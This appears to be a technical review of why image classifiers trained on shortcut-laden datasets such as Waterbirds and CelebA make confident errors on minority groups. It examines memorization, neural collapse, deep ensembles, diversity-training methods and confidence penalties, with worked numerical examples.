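In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) tested this by training a pretrained ResNet50 on Waterbirds until it converged, then blurring the training images and recording whether the predicted class changed.

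| Group | Predictions changed by blurring |
|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 3.5% |

Kumar then retrained the network, sampling changed and unchanged images equally often within each class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when sampling by the true groups. The procedure needs no group labels, and it helped even though only 169 of the 462 flagged images belonged to a minority group. The results come from one dataset and a single training run.

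These results support the idea that the network's fit to minority images is fragile, but memorization may not be the whole reason. The network correctly classified 77.8% of new images of landbirds on water, so it probably didn't need to memorize most of the training images in that group, yet blurring changed its predictions on over 70% of them. Blur destroys fine detail but preserves coarse structure and color, so it may remove the bird's bill and feathers and leave the water. That would lower the core term as well as the memorized one.

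Other researchers have looked for memorization inside the network. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that switching off up to three channels of a ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds shifted training accuracy by up to 12 points on a minority group, compared with about 2 on the majority groups, while test accuracy stayed relatively stable. But this network correctly classified only 48% of the training images of landbirds on water and 70% of those of waterbirds on land, so it had memorized far less than the networks with zero training error. *FairDropout* (2025) reports that, on CelebA, switching off fewer neurons is enough to change the prediction for minority images than for majority ones.

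### Larger models that do no worse

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, varied the depth and width of several kinds of network under standard training and found that larger networks never did clearly worse on the worst group. With pretrained weights, a ResNet152 had about 18% less worst-group error on Waterbirds than a ResNet18, while networks trained from scratch had about the same error at every size. These findings are compatible with the CelebA result, where the harm from size appeared under reweighting.

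The capacity to memorize training images is not enough by itself to lower worst-group accuracy. When LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks of increasing size and balanced the classes in a suitable way, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA kept improving well beyond the size at which the network fitted every training image. A plausible reason is that larger pretrained networks recognize the object more reliably, so a classifier that relies on the object has fewer images left to memorize.

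Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, prove that overparameterization improves predictions for the minority in a regression on random features, while it can worsen them in a plain linear regression. They assume that minority and majority inputs have the same distribution, so their setup has no equivalent of a background that contradicts the object.

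In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) found that in networks trained in the standard way, the distributions of logits for different groups were shifted copies of one another, as we would expect if the background adds a roughly constant term. They corrected for this with a separate decision threshold for each value of the shortcut, chosen on validation images. With this correction, larger models could improve worst-group error. In the running example, the threshold for land backgrounds would cancel the 6 points in favor of "landbird". For new birds in a forest, the log-odds of the correct class would then be 1, instead of −5 for a waterbird and 7 for a landbird. The classifier would get both right with a confidence of 0.73, but the correction requires knowing the background of every image.

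## Neural collapse and minority collapse

In the running example, a branch raises the log-odds for a memorized photograph of a waterbird in a forest to 7, the same as for a waterbird on water. The features from which the last layer computes the log-odds may still differ between the two photographs, but they can become the same if training continues long enough.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this effect. They trained three kinds of image network on seven standard datasets, including ImageNet, for 300 to 350 epochs. Every class had the same number of training images. They kept training after the networks fitted almost every training image, and four patterns emerged in the last-layer features:

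- The features of all training images in a class move towards their average, the class mean.
- The class means become equally distant from their common center, with the largest possible equal angles between them.
- Each class's weight vector in the last layer points in the same direction as its class mean.
- The network assigns every image to the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

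With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means approaches −1/(C − 1). Three class means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. Waterbirds and CelebA have two classes each, so the second pattern is automatic for them because two means always lie on opposite sides of their midpoint. A fully collapsed bird classifier would place every training waterbird at one point and every training landbird at another, with the decision boundary halfway between them.

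### How collapse could cause confident errors

The argument that collapse causes confident minority-group errors has four steps:

1. Late in training, the features of each class's training images shrink to a single point.
2. Waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water belong to the same class, so the difference between these groups disappears as well.
3. The network hasn't memorized a new waterbird on land, and its background draws it to the landbird point.
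4. The logits at that point are large, so the network is confident in the wrong answer.

This prediction differs from the one given by adding up the evidence. In the running example, adding up the evidence gives the new waterbird on land log-odds of −5, because the bird offsets part of the background's contribution. If the network mapped the image to the landbird point, the log-odds would be −7, and the network would be exactly as confident in this error as it is about an ordinary landbird.

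The large logits in step 4 don't follow from collapse, because all four patterns ignore scale. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, show this in a simplified network. Their model lets training choose each image's last-layer features freely, up to a limit E_H on the features' average squared length and a limit E_W on that of the class weight vectors. With equal-sized classes, every minimum of the cross-entropy loss is fully collapsed. For two classes, the log-odds at a class's own point are then

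2√(E_H × E_W).

If both limits are 3.5, the log-odds are 7 and the confidence is 0.999. If both are 0.35, the arrangement has the same shape, but the confidence is 0.67. The limits stand in for weight decay, so a collapsed network becomes confident because its logits grow.

Collapse doesn't explain the preference for the background in step 3 either. A collapsed network gives every training image of a class the same log-odds. This is the uniform margin that Puli and colleagues recommend, but a large network can also reach it by memorizing. Training features can therefore collapse whether the network recognizes birds or recognizes backgrounds and memorizes the exceptions.

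### Do the training features collapse?

The usual measure of the first pattern, NC1, compares the spread of features within classes with the spread between class means:

NC1 = (1/C) × trace(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where Σ_W is the covariance of the features within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and † marks the pseudo-inverse. It is zero when every class has shrunk to a point. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, report that over 300 epochs it fell from 1.25 to 0.004 on MNIST and from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10. They used squared error, so features can collapse without the endless logit growth of cross-entropy.

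These datasets have balanced classes and no labelled shortcut, and the models were trained for a long time. *MahaVar* (2026), which uses collapse to detect unfamiliar images, notes that complete collapse requires prolonged training after the training error reaches zero, although partial collapse appears earlier.

Hill and colleagues tested for neural collapse on Waterbirds and CelebA. They suspected that the majority group dominates each class mean and so biases the last layer. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50 three times on each dataset and estimated NC1 using ten random vectors. NC1 fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its final value on training images was within a factor of ten of its value on held-out images. They conclude that collapse probably has little influence on standard networks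 for these benchmarks.

Hill and colleagues seem to have measured the features before the network averaged them over positions in the image, which weakens this result. Their feature vectors have 100,352 entries, the same number that a ResNet50 computes before averaging (2,048 features at each of 49 positions). At that stage, a bird on the left of the picture produces different features from the same bird on the right. The last layer receives only the 2,048 averages, which could be more collapsed than the measurements suggest.

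*Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied collapse on several datasets with shortcuts. In one, Corrupted CIFAR-10, each class usually has its own kind of image damage, such as blur or frost, but 5% of training images have damage that doesn't match their class. During the first 60 epochs, accuracy on matching images rose quickly and the measures of collapse fell. The measures then stalled and stayed well above zero through epoch 500, whereas they approached zero on ordinary CIFAR-10. The loss on mismatched images eventually reached zero, but test accuracy on such images remained low and their features scattered.

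Wang and colleagues conclude that the features a network builds around a shortcut early in training hinder collapse. As a remedy, they attach a fixed vector to each training image that already encodes its shortcut value, so that the network gains less from learning the shortcut itself, and they replace this vector with zeros at test time. On photographs of cats and dogs where fur brightness is the shortcut, this raised accuracy on minority-group images from 76.6% to 92.2%, and the features collapsed further. If collapse were the main cause of minority-group errors, we would expect further collapse to lower this accuracy. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether they measured collapse on training or test images. If they used test images, minority features could well be scattered even in a network whose training features had collapsed.

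### Does the difference between groups disappear?

A small NC1 wouldn't prove that the groups have merged, because minority images make up so little of the average. With two classes, NC1 depends only on the spread along the line that joins the class means. Suppose an image's position on this line is proportional to its log-odds. Suppose also that 95% of the training images in each class have log-odds of 7, and that the other 5%, the memorized minority images, have log-odds of 3, as when memorization adds 8 points. NC1 is then about 0.008, which is lower than the final value for CIFAR-10 above, even though the minority training images are less than half as far from the boundary as the others.

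Features within a class can also differ even when they have collapsed by the usual measures. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with broader labels that each covered several of the original classes.

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, the features under each broad label still had a finer structure after collapse, and clustering them helped to recover the original classes that the label combined. Waterbirds on land and on water could remain distinguishable in the same way, although the rarity of waterbirds on land and the similarity of the birds in the two groups might affect this.

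Neural collapse does discard some information. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained a ResNet18 to separate animals from vehicles and then fine-tuned it to recognize the eight original classes. The more its training features had collapsed before fine-tuning, the lower its final accuracy was.

*Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) measures more directly how much the features encode the class and the shortcut. Its alignment loss is the average distance between the features of two images from the same class but different groups. It also estimates mutual information, which is how much the features reduce uncertainty about the class or the shortcut.

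In standard training on a version of Colored MNIST, the alignment loss and the information about color increased when color matched digit more often, while the information about the digit fell. In a two-dimensional plot of a standard network's features on Waterbirds, the images separated more clearly by background than by bird.

The table compares two other training methods that add a contrastive loss, which pulls some images' features together and pushes others apart. The simple version pulls together all images of the same class. Correct-N-Contrast pulls together images of the same class that received different predictions from an earlier standard network, and pushes apart images of different classes that received the same prediction.

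| Dataset | Contrastive training | Worst-group accuracy | Alignment loss | Information about class | Information about shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Simple | 62.3% | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Waterbirds | Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.002 |
| CelebA | Simple | 61.5% | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| CelebA | Correct-N-Contrast | 88.8% | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The simple version is an informative test because it is designed to produce collapse. Fang and colleagues prove that, in their model with equal-sized classes, every minimum of such a loss is fully collapsed. Yet on Waterbirds the resulting features still contained a lot of information about the background, and worst-group accuracy was about the same as the 62.6% from standard training. The two Waterbirds networks encoded the bird equally well and differed mainly in how much they encoded the background.

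These figures probably describe new images. In the training set, features that identify the bird also indicate the background 95% of the time, so a value as low as 0.002 is possible only in data where bird and background are nearly unrelated. The figures therefore can't show whether the groups merge in the training set. The alignment loss is also hard to interpret, because it includes the ordinary variation between any two photographs as well as the difference between groups.

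Zhang and colleagues prove that a class's worst-group loss exceeds its average loss by at most a multiple of the alignment loss, plus a term that shrinks as the groups grow. For the 56 images of waterbirds on land, at 95% certainty, that term is about 0.73 times the largest possible loss. The bound therefore guarantees little about this group's loss, even if its training features exactly match those of waterbirds on water.

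### Where new images land

Even if the training features collapse completely, confident errors on new images depend on where the network maps those images. Hui and colleagues distinguish two ways test features might collapse. In strong collapse, the features of every new image land on the point of its correct class. They consider this unrealistic because it would have to hold even for a network trained on ten images. In weak collapse, the features of every new image land on a class point, possibly the wrong one. Step 3 of the argument amounts to weak collapse on minority images.

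They trained networks on five standard datasets until the training loss was close to zero. In most cases the training features collapsed, though on some datasets they remained noticeably spread out. The test features were much more spread out than the training features in every case. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, they also fitted cluster centers to the test features without using the labels, and the features didn't collapse even to these centers. Training on more images made the test features less spread out and the training features more spread out. The datasets have no minority groups, but nothing suggests that the features of test images from rare groups would collapse when those of ordinary test images don't.

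On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues corrected most of the worst group's errors by retraining only the last layer. This suggests that the features of new waterbirds on land still differ from those of landbirds, because no last layer could tell the two apart if their features were exactly the same.

A weaker version of step 3 still holds, because an image can be misclassified with high confidence without reaching the wrong point. If the training images have log-odds of 14, a new image only a third of the way from the boundary to the wrong point is misclassified with a confidence of 0.99. This version requires only that the background outweigh the bird and that the logits have grown large. Both can happen without collapse, while the features of each class are still spread out.

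Neural collapse could make a network equally confident about all its training images, including the memorized ones, but there is no good evidence that it makes errors on new minority images more confident. At most, it adds to the other causes late in training. Hill and colleagues describe its role in group robustness as unclear, citing one study that found less biased representations under collapse and another that found groups harder to separate. Researchers could test its effect directly by recording the averaged features and log-odds of each group throughout training and checking whether confidence in minority-group errors rises when the training features collapse.

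### Minority collapse

Minority collapse concerns rare classes rather than minority groups. Fang and colleagues discovered it by giving some classes in their model many more training images than others. As the ratio of class sizes grows, the rare classes' weight vectors in the last layer move closer together. In numerical solutions, these vectors become identical once the ratio passes a finite threshold, but Fang and colleagues proved only that the vectors merge as the ratio goes to infinity.

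Once the vectors are identical, the network gives all the rare classes the same probability, whatever the image shows. The researchers confirmed the effect in VGG and ResNet networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. At a ratio of 1,000, which left five or six training images per rare class, test accuracy on those classes fell.

The threshold depends on regularization as well as class size. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) derives the threshold for a similar model.

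According to this 2023 analysis, the rare classes merge when the regularization strength exceeds √n/N, where n is the number of images in each rare class and N is the total number of images. With five classes of 500 images and five of 100, the threshold is √100/3,000, or 0.0033. Numerical experiments matched this value.

Minority collapse doesn't by itself produce confident errors. If three rare classes always receive equal probabilities, none of them can receive more than a third, so any highly confident prediction must be for a common class. The model explains why the network can't tell the rare classes apart, but not why the network would confidently predict a common one.

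Minority collapse also has no direct counterpart in Waterbirds or CelebA. Each dataset has two classes, so at most one is rare, and it has no other rare class to merge with. Waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water share one weight vector, so the minority group has no vector of its own. A network that had to name both the bird and the background would have four classes, and the two rare ones could merge. But it would then confuse waterbirds on land with landbirds on water, whereas the error to explain is confusing waterbirds on land with landbirds on land.

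To extend the result to groups, a theory would have to restrict the features. In Fang and colleagues' model, training can give any image any features, so moving a waterbird in a forest to the waterbird point is no harder than moving one on a lake. A suitable model would start images with similar backgrounds at similar features and penalize separating them. It would then have to show that, below some group size, the network leaves the minority images with the wrong class instead of incurring that penalty.

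Even such a result might not apply to these networks. Fang and colleagues point out that minority collapse prevents a network from reaching zero training error, because it can't tell the training images of one rare class from those of another. But Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds networks fitted even the minority-group training images.

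## Why deep ensembles share the error

You can test a network's confidence by training several networks and checking whether they agree. A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, trained separately on the same images. They differ only in their random initial weights and the order of the training images. The ensemble's prediction is usually the average of their probabilities.

A deep ensemble's average prediction is less confident when its members disagree. If one network gives "landbird" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, the average is 0.5, although each network is almost certain. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which evaluates ensembles on engineering simulations, notes that the method never compares a new input with the training inputs. If the members have converged on highly correlated solutions, their predictions stay close even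 when all of them are wrong.

### What averaging does to a shared error

Suppose that some members of an ensemble behave like the network in the running example, which gives a new waterbird on land log-odds of −5, while others rely on the bird and give it +5. The ensemble then assigns these probabilities to "landbird":

| Members | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Five that use the shortcut | 0.993 | 0.993 |
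| Four that use the shortcut, one that uses the bird | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| One that uses the shortcut, one that uses the bird | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If one member in five predicts the correct class, the ensemble's average probability for the wrong class falls well below 0.9. Small differences between members that share the shortcut barely change this average. For example, two members with log-odds of −4 and −6 for the correct class give the wrong class an average probability of 0.990.

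*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) defines an ensemble's diversity as its members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. For the pair in the last row, the members' losses of 5.007 and 0.007 average 2.507, and the ensemble's loss is 0.693, so the diversity is 1.81. The five shortcut members have a diversity of zero, and their ensemble's loss stays at 5.007. Averaging the members' probabilities never gives a loss higher than their average loss, but it gives a lower one only when the members disagree.

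### Do random starts produce disagreement?

Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on two synthetic datasets. A single network was about 75% accurate on each. In one dataset, all the inputs were equally simple. Networks with different random starts relied on different inputs, and averaging improved accuracy by about 15% with five members and 20% with ten. In the other dataset, one input was simpler than the rest but carried no information for half of the examples. Every network relied on that input and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten members all stayed at 75%.

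These results concern accuracy, not confidence. The networks may have been unsure about the mistakes they shared, because those mistakes occurred where the simple input was ambiguous. Shah and colleagues suggest that in practice ensembles improve accuracy by combining several simple, noisy features, such as color and texture, rather than by learning complex ones, such as shape.

Results on Waterbirds also suggest that the networks in an ensemble share the error. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained pairs of networks in the standard way. The better network of each pair had an average test accuracy of 86.0%, compared with 85.8% for the pair's ensemble. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, removed both minority groups from the training set. An ensemble of two networks then had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Using a few labelled test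 images to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%, so neither network can have relied much on the bird.

Bayesian logistic regression averages more thoroughly than a deep ensemble, but it can fail too. It averages over all possible weights, giving more influence to those that fit the data well. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) applies it to a toy problem in which a shortcut usually agrees with the core feature, and finds that, like an ordinary classifier, it is highly confident over a large region where it is wrong. The paper studies active learning, in which people label the images that a classifier is least sure about. This procedure misses confident errors, so it doesn't add the images that would correct them.

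### Many shortcuts instead of one

Averaging does help when there are many shortcuts and the members use different ones. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. In the training images, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. The test image shows a brown dog on grass. One network uses the animal's shape and the background, and scores dog 0.4, cow 0.6 and camel 0. Another uses shape and fur, and scores dog 0.4, cow 0 and camel 0.6. Both are wrong, but the average scores are 0.4 for dog and 0.3 each for cow and camel, so the ensemble correctly answers "dog".

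This kind of correction needs at least three classes. In a two-class task such as Waterbirds, two networks that misclassify the same image both predict the same wrong class, so their average does too.

In the theoretical model that Lin and colleagues analyze, each feature in effect casts one vote for a class. Suppose there are three classes and a network uses two core features, which always vote correctly, and three shortcuts, which vote at random on new data. The shortcuts outvote the core features only if all three pick the same wrong class, which has a probability of 7.4%. Averaging two networks with no features in common combines four core votes with six shortcut votes, and the probability that a wrong class gets the most votes falls to 1.9%. Both figures exclude ties. If the two networks use the same five features, averaging them leaves the probability at 7.4%.

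To test this on images, the researchers added 32 colored patches to handwritten digits. In training, the color of each patch indicated the digit. At test time, each patch had a 40% chance of taking a random color instead. Two networks that started from different random weights were each 99.2% accurate, and their ensemble was 99.8% accurate. When the chance was 70%, the ensemble raised accuracy from about 71% to 78.6%. Blacking out single patches showed that the two networks relied on different ones. The researchers then gave all 32 patches in each image the same color, which left only one shortcut. With a 40% chance of a random color, the networks were 64.1% and 64.2% accurate, and the ensemble was 64.1%.

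Waterbirds is closer to the version with one shortcut, because its backgrounds differ mainly in whether they show land or water. An ordinary photo collection may contain many weaker shortcuts, so an ensemble that does well on it could still fail on Waterbirds.

Lin and colleagues also prove, for networks merged by averaging their weights, that the benefit shrinks when one network is much more confident than the other. Averaging log-odds has the same weakness. If a shortcut network gives the correct class log-odds of −10 and a bird network gives it +5, the average is −2.5, and the ensemble gives the wrong class a probability of 0.92. Averaging their probabilities would give 0.50. Since logits grow during training, members that train for different lengths of time could easily differ this much.

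### Training members to disagree

If random starts don't produce a network that relies on the bird, researchers can change the training objective to encourage the networks to disagree with each other. This requires extra images in which the bird and the background sometimes conflict, because the labels already determine the right answers on the training images. The extra images can be unlabelled.

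D-BAT, the method that Pagliardini and colleagues introduced, trains one network in the standard way and then trains another to minimize

cross-entropy on the training images + α × agreement on the unlabelled images.

The number α sets the strength of the second term. For one unlabelled image and two classes,

agreement = −log(p₁q₀ + p₀q₁),

where p₁ and p₀ are the first network's probabilities for the two classes, and q₁ and q₀ are the new network's. If each network drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, the sum in brackets would be the chance that the answers differ. Suppose the first network gives "landbird" 0.993 for a waterbird in a forest. The penalty is 4.3 if the new network does the same, and 0.01 if it is equally confident in "waterbird". Since the new network must also fit the training labels, it can often lower the penalty most easily by using a different feature.

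Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for a simple case with two features that both match the label in every training example. If the first network uses only one of them, and the unlabelled data cover all the other combinations evenly, the best solution for the new network uses only the other feature.

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains a single network with several output layers, or heads, usually two. Each head must fit the training labels, and training also minimizes the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled images, so that one head's prediction gives as little information as possible about the other's. Two heads that always give opposite answers may be using exactly the same feature. D-BAT rewards this disagreement, but DivDis penalizes it because each head's answer can be predicted from the other's.

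The table gives test accuracies for D-BAT. In the first three datasets, the shortcut matched the label in every training image.

| Dataset | Standard network | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% (digits 0–4 only) |
| Digit stacked with a coat or dress | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit stacked with a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
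| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | Not tested |

These are the accuracies of the better network in each pair. The small gain on Waterbirds is an average over the test set, so it doesn't show how much the minority groups gained.

Lee and colleagues report that DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% on Waterbirds without minority images, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary ensemble. DivDis used only four labelled test images to choose a head, yet it did better than retraining the last layer on 128. On the usual CelebA data, however, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a competing method that used group labels to choose its settings.

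### Which unlabelled images?

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that the performance of both D-BAT and DivDis depends heavily on the unlabelled images. On the stacked digits and vehicles, D-BAT worked best when the digit always contradicted the vehicle in the unlabelled images, and DivDis worked best when the two were unrelated. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the unlabelled images departed from a method's best case.

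D-BAT has trouble with unrelated features because it penalizes agreement on every unlabelled image, including the half on which the digit and the vehicle indicate the same class. A second network that uses the vehicle still agrees with the first on that half, whereas one that reverses the digit's meaning disagrees with it on every unlabelled image. Benoit and colleagues show in a two-dimensional example that D-BAT's second classifier then uses the same shortcut with the classes reversed.

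Accuracy also depends on the choice of network. On Waterbirds and a dataset of household and office objects, the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining was up to 20 points less accurate than the best. Using more than two members didn't meaningfully improve the results. Training members to disagree doesn't remove a network's tendency to learn some features over others, so it may just lead to the next shortcut.

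Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that if the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the new network can use that difference to disagree without learning anything about the object. Suppose the unlabelled bird photographs came from a different camera. The new network could reverse its predictions for that camera and still rely on backgrounds for the original one. The ensemble would then appear diverse on the unlabelled images, but its members would still make the same confident errors on waterbirds in forests.

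Suitable images may also be hard to collect, because they must include the rare combinations of features missing from the training set. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) generates them with a diffusion model. All the features in the model's training images are perfectly correlated, yet some of the images it generates combine features in new ways. The generated images look unrealistic if the model is trained too little, and they reproduce the familiar combinations if it is trained too much.

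They trained 100 ResNet-18 networks on each of three datasets, one of simple colored shapes and two of faces, and tested which feature each network relied on. Without a disagreement term, every network relied on the same shortcut. The table shows the largest share of networks that any of five disagreement terms steered away from that shortcut, and the drop in accuracy when generated images were used. Accuracies are averaged over the networks and measured on held-out images in which the features match as they did in training.

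| Dataset | Shortcut | Left the shortcut, real images | Left the shortcut, generated images | Accuracy without disagreement | Accuracy with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored shapes | Color | 16% | 11% | 100% | 79% |
| UTKFace | Ethnicity | 38% | 23% | 92% | 82% |
| CelebA | Pale skin | 14% | 9% | 86% | 65% |

Most networks kept the shortcut with real images, and the loss of accuracy on CelebA is large given that only nine of 100 networks changed. So few networks without the shortcut would also do little to reduce the ensemble's confidence in the wrong class. If 91 networks gave a minority image log-odds of −5 for the correct class and nine gave it +5, the ensemble would assign the wrong class a probability of 0.90. With 23 networks at +5, as on UTKFace, that probability would be 0.77.

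Making the networks disagree more strongly lowers accuracy further. In *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, an earlier version of this work, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) turned 46% of the UTKFace networks away from ethnicity, but average accuracy on a two-class task fell from 93.1% to 58.8%.

### Disagreement over the wrong features

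A network that stops relying on one shortcut may switch to another rather than learn the core feature. On the colored shapes, most of the networks that stopped following color followed size instead, and with generated images no disagreement term led more than 2% of them to follow shape. If the label refers to shape, such an ensemble's predictions may be somewhat uncertain, but hardly any of its members use the right feature.

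Ensemble members can disagree without using different features. Jeffares and colleagues studied joint training, which minimizes the loss of the ensemble's average prediction instead of each member's own loss. This rewards diversity directly, because the ensemble's loss equals the members' average loss minus their diversity. The researchers found that members could become more diverse by shifting their outputs in opposite directions, so that the shifts canceled in the average. This "learner collusion", as they call it, lowered the training loss, but the improvement didn't carry over to new images. On ImageNet, five jointly trained ResNet-18 networks were 62.7% accurate, compared with 68.1% for five trained independently. High diversity on the training set is therefore weak evidence that an ensemble will be uncertain where it should be.

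### Averaging the members or choosing one

Even when one member has learned to use the bird and another the background, averaging their predictions doesn't identify a waterbird in a forest. The average probability for "waterbird" is 0.5, which replaces a confident error with an unsure prediction that a user can set aside. Choosing the member that uses the bird gives the right answer with a probability of 0.993, but it discards the disagreement between the members, so its errors can be as confident as those of a single network.

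Choosing a head also requires information that the training images don't contain. Lee and colleagues ask a person to label the unlabelled images, usually 16, on which the heads' predictions differ most. On the stacked digits and vehicles, one label was enough. A person can instead look at heat maps of the image regions that each head uses and pick the head that responds to the object. Both procedures work only if some head has learned the core feature and the person knows what the label should mean.

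The evidence on D-BAT's confidence comes from unfamiliar images. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, using images from the other five as unlabelled data, and tested them on CIFAR-100, whose classes were new to the networks. Ordinary ensembles and networks with Monte Carlo dropout classified many of these images with a probability above 0.9, while most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7. The D-BAT ensembles were slightly less accurate on the five original classes, at 91.2% compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles. But because the confidence test used only new classes, it doesn't show whether D-BAT lowers confidence when a familiar object appears against a background that usually goes with another familiar class. Lee and colleagues measured only accuracy, not confidence.

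*Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) varies the strength of the shortcut and measures the uncertainty of ensembles with three and five members. On one digit dataset with a perfect shortcut, the members became fully confident and disagreed completely on almost all test images. Their averaged prediction would then have low confidence, even though each member was confident. On another dataset, the members began to agree more late in training. The paper also notes that as an ensemble grows, some of its members become more likely to converge on the same predictions. However, it reports uncertainty for the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence, which leaves out the confident errors.

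## Whether penalizing confidence in training helps

A deep ensemble can't lower the confidence of an error that all its members share. A more direct approach is to train a single network with a loss that penalizes high confidence. This could shrink all the log-odds, so that the network makes the same mistakes less confidently, or it could change how much the network relies on the bird and the background, so that it makes fewer mistakes. Shrinking the log-odds evenly leaves accuracy unchanged, so a gain in accuracy suggests a change in the features the network relies on.

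### Shrinking every logit

Temperature scaling has only the first effect. After training, it divides every logit by a single number, the temperature. *Selective Learning* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the standard example of calibrating a trained network, with the temperature fitted on validation images.

In the running example, a temperature of 4 divides the log-odds by 4, from 7 to 1.75 for the waterbird on water and from −5 to −1.25 for the new waterbird on land. Confidence falls from 0.999 to 0.85 on the first image and from 0.993 to 0.78 on the second. Both the right answer and the wrong one now look more doubtful, but their order by confidence is unchanged.

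The best temperature depends on the validation set. If 95% of the backgrounds match, it is about 2.1, and the minority-group error still has a confidence of 0.92. If half of them match, as in the Waterbirds validation set, the best temperature is about 18, and confidence falls to 0.59 on matching images and 0.57 on the others. These low values are appropriate for a classifier that gets half of the images wrong, but they are so similar that they hardly help a user identify the errors.

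### Three penalties on confidence

Label smoothing, the entropy penalty and focal loss all act during training. In the formulas below, p is the probability of the true class and K is the number of classes.

Label smoothing changes the targets. The true class gets a target of 1 − ε + ε/K instead of 1, and every other class gets ε/K instead of 0. With two classes and ε = 0.1, the loss is

−0.95 log p − 0.05 log(1 − p).

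This is lowest at p = 0.95, or log-odds of 2.9, so a training image that goes beyond this point is pulled back.

The entropy penalty, which Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, tested on large networks, subtracts a multiple of the entropy H of the predicted probabilities:

−log p − βH, where H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, the loss is lowest when m × p = 1/β, where m is the log-odds of the true class and p is its probability. For β = 1, the log-odds are 1.3 and the confidence is 0.78. For β = 0.1, the log-odds are 10, so the penalty barely limits confidence.

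Pereyra and colleagues show that label smoothing and the entropy penalty are closely related. Both penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Label smoothing uses the divergence from the uniform distribution to the prediction, and the entropy penalty uses the divergence from the prediction to the uniform distribution. In practice, the difference matters most for very confident predictions, which label smoothing keeps pulling toward the uniform distribution while the entropy penalty's pull fades.

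Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the true class:

−(1 − p)^γ log p.

Han and colleagues note that a general form of focal loss is an upper bound on cross-entropy with an entropy penalty of strength γ. But focal loss never pushes an image's log-odds, m, back down. When m is large, the loss is close to exp(−(γ + 1)m), so on separable data the log-odds still grow without limit, though more slowly than under cross-entropy. With γ = 3, they are roughly a quarter as large after the same long training.

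In Waterbirds, 98.4% of images with land backgrounds show landbirds. For a classifier that relies only on the background as a shortcut, the average of each loss on these images is lowest at the following probabilities.

| Loss | Probability of "landbird" on every land image | Confidence limit if the network fits every training image |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.984 | None |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
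| Entropy penalty, β = 1 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 0.76 | None |

Each penalty lowers the classifier's confidence in its wrong answers on waterbirds on land and in its correct answers on landbirds by exactly the same amount.

Memorization doesn't change this much. Suppose label smoothing holds every training image at log-odds of 2.9, the minority images reach that value through memorized details, and the bird and background terms keep their ratio of 1 to 6. A new waterbird on land then gets log-odds of −2.1, so the classifier mislabels it with a confidence of 0.89. Dividing the original logits by 2.4 would have given the same result.

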